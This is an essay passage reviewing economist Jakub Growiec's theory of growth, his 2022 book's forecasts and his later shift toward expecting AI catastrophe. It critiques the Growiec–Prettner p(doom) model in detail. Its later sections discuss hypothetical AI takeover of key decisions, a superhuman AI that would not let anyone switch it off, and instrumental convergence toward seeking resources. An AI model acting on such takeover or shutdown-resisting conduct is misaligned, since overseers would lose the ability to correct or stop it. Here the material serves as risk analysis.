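Growiec's equation for this period doesn't reproduce that episode. In the May 2025 slides, Growiec reduces it to Y ≈ N × F(ζ, Ah) for an economy without machines. Output per worker is then F(ζ, Ah), which depends on each worker's strength and know-how but not on the number of workers, N. A plague that killed a third of the workers would cut output by a third and leave the survivors no better off, because the equation omits land. It does include a separate reason for stagnation, since human muscle limits what better knowledge can achieve until engines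 remove that limit. Land and muscle may both have held back growth, but only the land limit in Galor's theory predicts higher wages after a plague.

Growiec and colleagues reply that unified growth theory explains the shift from farming to industry but cannot explain the shift from industry to the digital economy. This is a fair description of the theory's range. Their own framework covers both shifts but takes the arrival of the new machines as given, whereas Galor explains in causal detail how the shift to industry came about.

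### Technology or institutions

Neither theory explains growth mainly by institutions, which to economists are the rules of a society, such as property rights, courts and limits on rulers. In the sixth chapter, Growiec goes further and claims that lasting growth comes from technological progress rather than institutions. He says institutions play a causal role only when they are "blatantly bad".

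The best-known evidence against him comes from Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Rich countries may have good institutions because they can afford them, so a correlation between institutions and income is weak evidence that institutions make countries rich. To address this problem, they used the death rates of early European settlers in a 2001 study of 64 former colonies. Colonial powers tended to set up regimes for extracting wealth where many settlers died, while settlers who survived built institutions that protected their own property. Both kinds of institutions tended to last. If settler death rates affect income today only through institutions, they can be used to isolate the effect of institutions on income. The study estimated that raising Nigeria's institutions to the level of Chile's could eventually multiply its income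 about sevenfold.

Critics have attacked both steps. David Albouy showed in 2012 that 36 of the 64 countries had mortality figures taken from other countries, and that the result weakens without them. Edward Glaeser and co-authors argued that settlers also brought their education, which could explain later wealth just as well.

Even if its findings hold in full, the study explains only why some countries are richer than others at a time when all could in principle use the same technology. Growiec is trying to explain why the best available technology, and with it the world economy, kept advancing over thousands of years. Institutions could explain why Nigeria is poor today even if ideas explain why the world as a whole grew. A model by Ulanowicz, Valverde and several co-authors supports Growiec's view that ideas drive world growth. In the model, people make new goods only by combining and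 modifying old ones, and this alone produces a long stasis followed by an explosion about 250 years ago, much like the record of world GDP over 2,000 years. Such a model can't explain why the explosion began in Britain.

The exception for blatantly bad institutions is a bigger problem. In *Enlarging the Bounds of Human Empire*, DeLong blames the failure of growth before 1500 on oligarchy. He argues that many easy technical improvements were available, but elites gained more from force and fraud than from investing in them. If DeLong is right, blatantly bad institutions were normal for most of recorded history, and the exception covers most of the cases that the rule is meant to explain. Growiec could answer that institutions improved because technology changed what elites stood to gain, but then institutions and technology developed together, and neither simply underlies the other.

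Growiec ends the chapter by calling for better global institutions to manage digital technology. This is consistent with the rest of the chapter only if he wants them for a purpose other than growth, such as safety or a fairer division of the gains.

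## The forecasts of 2022, their reception and what has happened since

In the book's eighth chapter, Growiec places the coming decades between the extremes of secular stagnation (a lasting period of very slow growth) and a technological singularity (after which growth and technical change would be too fast to project from past trends). He is more confident in some of his forecasts than in others, and they depend on different conditions being met first.

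| Forecast | Condition | How sure Growiec is |
|---|---|---|
| Data grow about ten times as fast as GDP | None, since he thinks they already do | "Highly suggestive evidence" |
| World GDP slows down | World population levels off | Probable |
| Digital growth continues | None | Likely |
| A new revolution in energy or hardware, or AGI | Digital growth continues | Possible |
| Technological singularity | AGI arrives | Almost certain |
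| Long stagnation or decline | None | Unlikely, but not negligible |

As long as some essential tasks need human thought, GDP depends on how many people there are and how well they think. Schooling can improve how well people think, but Growiec told Obserwator Finansowy that the capacity of the brain limits how far it can do so. Once the population stops growing, nearly all further economic growth has to come from new ideas, and the number of people who might find them no longer increases.

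AGI would override such a slowdown, so much depends on which comes first. In 2024, the United Nations projected that world population would peak in the mid-2080s. Population growth is already falling, so GDP growth should start to slow well before then, but that still leaves decades in which AGI could arrive.

Growiec has since changed what he counts as a singularity. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026), a set of seminar slides, lists four scenarios. Without full automation, growth either stagnates or stays roughly steady. In his baseline scenario, full automation raises economic growth to the growth rate of computing power. The fourth scenario is a singularity, which also requires a new kind of programmable hardware to replace today's computers, so AGI alone would not bring one. He still expects AI to speed up growth about tenfold, so the change is partly in terminology.

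### Side effects and policy

In the ninth chapter, *Side Effects of Growth*, Growiec (2022) argues that faster growth brings mounting unintended harm. People have always damaged their surroundings and themselves in the pursuit of control, but the ecological damage became most obvious after the industrial revolution and the psychological damage after the digital revolution. He also describes information overflow, in which people receive more information than they can take in. This makes it harder to decide well, both in daily life and in global policy, and lowers research productivity.

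Information overflow is one reason why fast digital growth may not show up in GDP. If attention is scarce, the world's data can double every two or three years without helping anyone to produce more.

In chapter 8, Growiec proposes a global system of accounts that would measure data as national accounts measure output. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, is a step in this direction. It counts data as an asset that firms produce, though it values them by their cost and does not track their volume. The book's last two chapters are called "Challenges of the Digital Era" and "Bracing for Artificial General Intelligence". By 2025 his advice was to stop building AGI. On his homepage, he called the present the "last chance to pause unsafe AI development" and asked readers to join PauseAI, a campaign group.

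### Reception

No full review of the book seems to have appeared. SGH, Growiec's university, gave him a third-grade Rector's Prize for it in October 2023. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists two citations of the book. Its page *Details about Jakub Growiec* lists nine for the 2019 working paper on the hardware-software model and 49 for one of his early articles on production functions. Indexes of this kind cover books poorly, so the book's true number is probably higher. But economists who want to use the framework have little need to cite the book, because the Brookings paper presents the framework with equations and data.

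Growiec himself has used the book more regularly than anyone else. In the 2026 slides, he credits it with the idea of local control maximization and the comparison between the rise of humans and the rise of AI.

### How Growiec came to expect a catastrophe

In an undated interview with Obserwator Finansowy, Growiec still thought AGI unlikely within 20 to 40 years. The interview must have taken place between 2020 and 2022, because it mentions an award he won in 2020 and describes the book as unpublished. He already believed that people could not simply unplug a more intelligent machine, since it would foresee the attempt, but he called such remarks "speculation and science fiction". He compared automation to the industrial revolution, which raised inequality at first and benefited everybody in the end.

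By the autumn of 2023, Growiec had changed his mind about the danger of AI. That November he published an article in Polish, in whose title he asks whether AGI will kill us and answers that strong arguments suggest it will. He discussed the change in *The Hardware-Software Framework* (Growiec, 2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. He partly credited posts he had read there, and wrote that he had come to understand that future growth "will most likely no longer benefit humanity" and was moving his research to existential risk.

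His timeline also shortened. In the interview he had thought superintelligence improbable even by about 2060, but in *The Apocalypse is Near*, an essay of March 2025, he expected it by around 2037.

In 2025 Growiec put his p(doom) at 85%, and at more than 90% if AGI arrives. If all the danger comes from AGI, his probability of AGI arriving must be between 85% and 94%. More than a third of his 15% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and possibly all of it, therefore comes from the possibility that nobody builds AGI. In his 2026 book chapter *Sztuczna inteligencja i wzrost gospodarczy w perspektywie technologicznej osobliwości*, Growiec argues that people will very probably lose control of superhuman AGI if they build it, and that a good outcome requires them to solve the alignment problem first. He also worries about outcomes other than extinction, and in Obserwator Finansowy's *Świat ery AGI*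 (2025) he warned of extreme inequality, a humanity divided into castes, and dictatorships run by AGI.

Growiec's theory of motives changed much less. The book describes local control maximization as the goal of people, and in a forum comment he describes it as the default goal of an advanced AI. He adds that such an AI need not have any final goal above the four intermediate ones, and that humanity probably has none either. The usual argument for instrumental convergence starts from a final goal, so it would not apply to an AI without one. Such an AI would need some other reason to seek resources, such as training that rewards it for doing so.

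### The economics of p(doom)

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Growiec and Klaus Prettner, an economist at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, ask how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the growth that transformative AI (TAI) could bring. TAI means machines that, without help, do every economically valuable task better than people.

The authors divide the danger into four steps, each with its own probability:

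- p₁: TAI arrives within a given period.
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but nobody can correct them when circumstances change.

Catastrophe can follow from bad goals or from good goals that later go wrong, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 0.5, p(doom) is 19%. If they are 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, it is 85%, or 94% once TAI exists. The authors use this second set to illustrate an estimate by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, but it also matches both of Growiec's figures. They call these values rough guesses, since nobody had asked experts about the four steps separately.

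In the second step, Growiec and Prettner apply the bottleneck argument from the hardware-software framework to decision-making power. Managers, politicians and generals also perform tasks that production requires. If people keep these tasks, slow human decisions hold back everything else, so Growiec and Prettner conclude that a singularity requires an AI takeover. They also expect competition to bring about this takeover, because a firm that lets AI make decisions can outpace a firm that does not.

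This argument shows that people would have to give up routine decisions, but not that they would have to give up all control. Shareholders own companies without running them, and a limit that people set once doesn't delay every later decision. The authors would answer that shareholders can dismiss a manager, whereas a superhuman AI would not let anyone switch it off. So the disagreement is again about instrumental convergence.

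The paper describes five ways things could go wrong after an AI takeover. The AI may not care about people. It may pursue too narrow a version of human welfare, one that leaves out fresh water, for example, or too wide a version that includes something lethal. The side effects of growth may build up until they kill people. Or the AI may stop working after people have come to depend on it. The fourth, the buildup of side effects, resembles chapter 9 of the book, although the paper takes the mathematics for it from work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell. The paper appears to cite the book itself for two other claims: that the accumulation of computers and robots will drive growth, and that people will not leave such a large opportunity unused for long.

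The authors then compare two futures. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no threat. With a takeover, consumption grows by 30% a year for as long as people survive. They add up the well-being in each future, discounting later years at 3% a year.

The result depends mostly on θ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so rapid growth is worth a great deal. If θ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much consumption grows. At 1.5, the authors' preferred value, building TAI is worthwhile only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain but comes later, building TAI is worthwhile only if extinction is at least 196 years away.

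These numbers rest on an assumption about poverty. The model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and the published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This is roughly what an American consumes in a year, in dollars, so the minimum works out at about one dollar a year. With θ at 1.5, anyone that far above it already enjoys 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being, and growth has almost nothing left to add. A minimum of $1,000 a year, close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, changes the answer a great deal:

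| θ | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With a minimum of $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

The earliest acceptable date for certain extinction also moves closer, from 196 years away to about 81. A 9% limit on the risk still rules out TAI for anyone who shares Growiec's estimate of more than 90%. But someone who put the risk at 5% would now go ahead, whereas under the published figures they would stop.

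Growiec and Prettner's other main result is that, with θ at 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This result is more robust, since the higher minimum only lowers the figure to about 75%. But the model's economy grows by 30% a year, so giving up 87.5% of consumption would put people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise be. That is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up the same share of income would be today. The model also assumes that the payment is certain to remove the risk.

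The authors compare these figures with actual spending, such as the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and call the underinvestment "colossal". But what people in a much richer world would pay for certain safety doesn't show how much to spend on research now, though current spending may well be too low. The authors also claim that even AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimate would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption. However, that calculation begins after a takeover and assumes a risk of about 2%, while LeCun's own estimate is below 0.01%.

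### The forecasts and the evidence of 2026

Chapter 8's forecast that digital growth would continue is the easiest to check, and it has come true, though in 2022 it was also the safest forecast in the chapter. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 150% a year, compared with the 26–41% that the book's doubling times imply for digital technology and the 2–3.5% they imply for world GDP. By this measure, digital technology is now growing far more than ten times as fast as GDP. But AI chips are the fastest-growing part of computing, and their growth has slowed since 2023, when it was roughly sixfold a year. Growiec and Prettner expect GDP to keep pace with general-purpose computing and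 robots, but not with AI chips.

Little of this has reached GDP. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that data centre construction had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or by 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Growiec's theory predicts this under partial automation, but we would see the same if AI never did much for growth, so the evidence doesn't favour either explanation. Growiec had also cautioned in the interview with Obserwator Finansowy that GDP is largely a measure of physical activity and that digital growth might not raise it one for one. That caution is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

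Evidence on AI's abilities bears more directly on his timelines. METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. If the trend continued, by late 2028 models would complete, half the time, tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours). The tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers, and an economy that relied on machines that fail half the time would still need people. Even so, Growiec's view before publication, that AGI was improbable for 20 to 40 years, now looks much weaker than his 2025 estimate of a dozen years.

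Four years is too short a time to test the other forecasts. World population is still growing, so the condition for the GDP slowdown has not been met. A long stagnation would take decades to recognize, and Growiec's low estimate of its probability is open to dispute. Growiec and Prettner note that the OECD's projections to 2100 point to such a stagnation. Growiec doubts it because he thinks full automation will probably become possible, but the data on past growth do not establish this.

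The forecast that the arrival of AGI would almost certainly mark a singularity can be tested only once AGI exists, and whether it exists yet depends on how it is defined. Some writers, whom Growiec and Prettner cite, argue that it already does. If they are right, the lack of a jump in growth is strong evidence against the forecast. If AGI means AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that people can do, the forecast cannot be tested yet.
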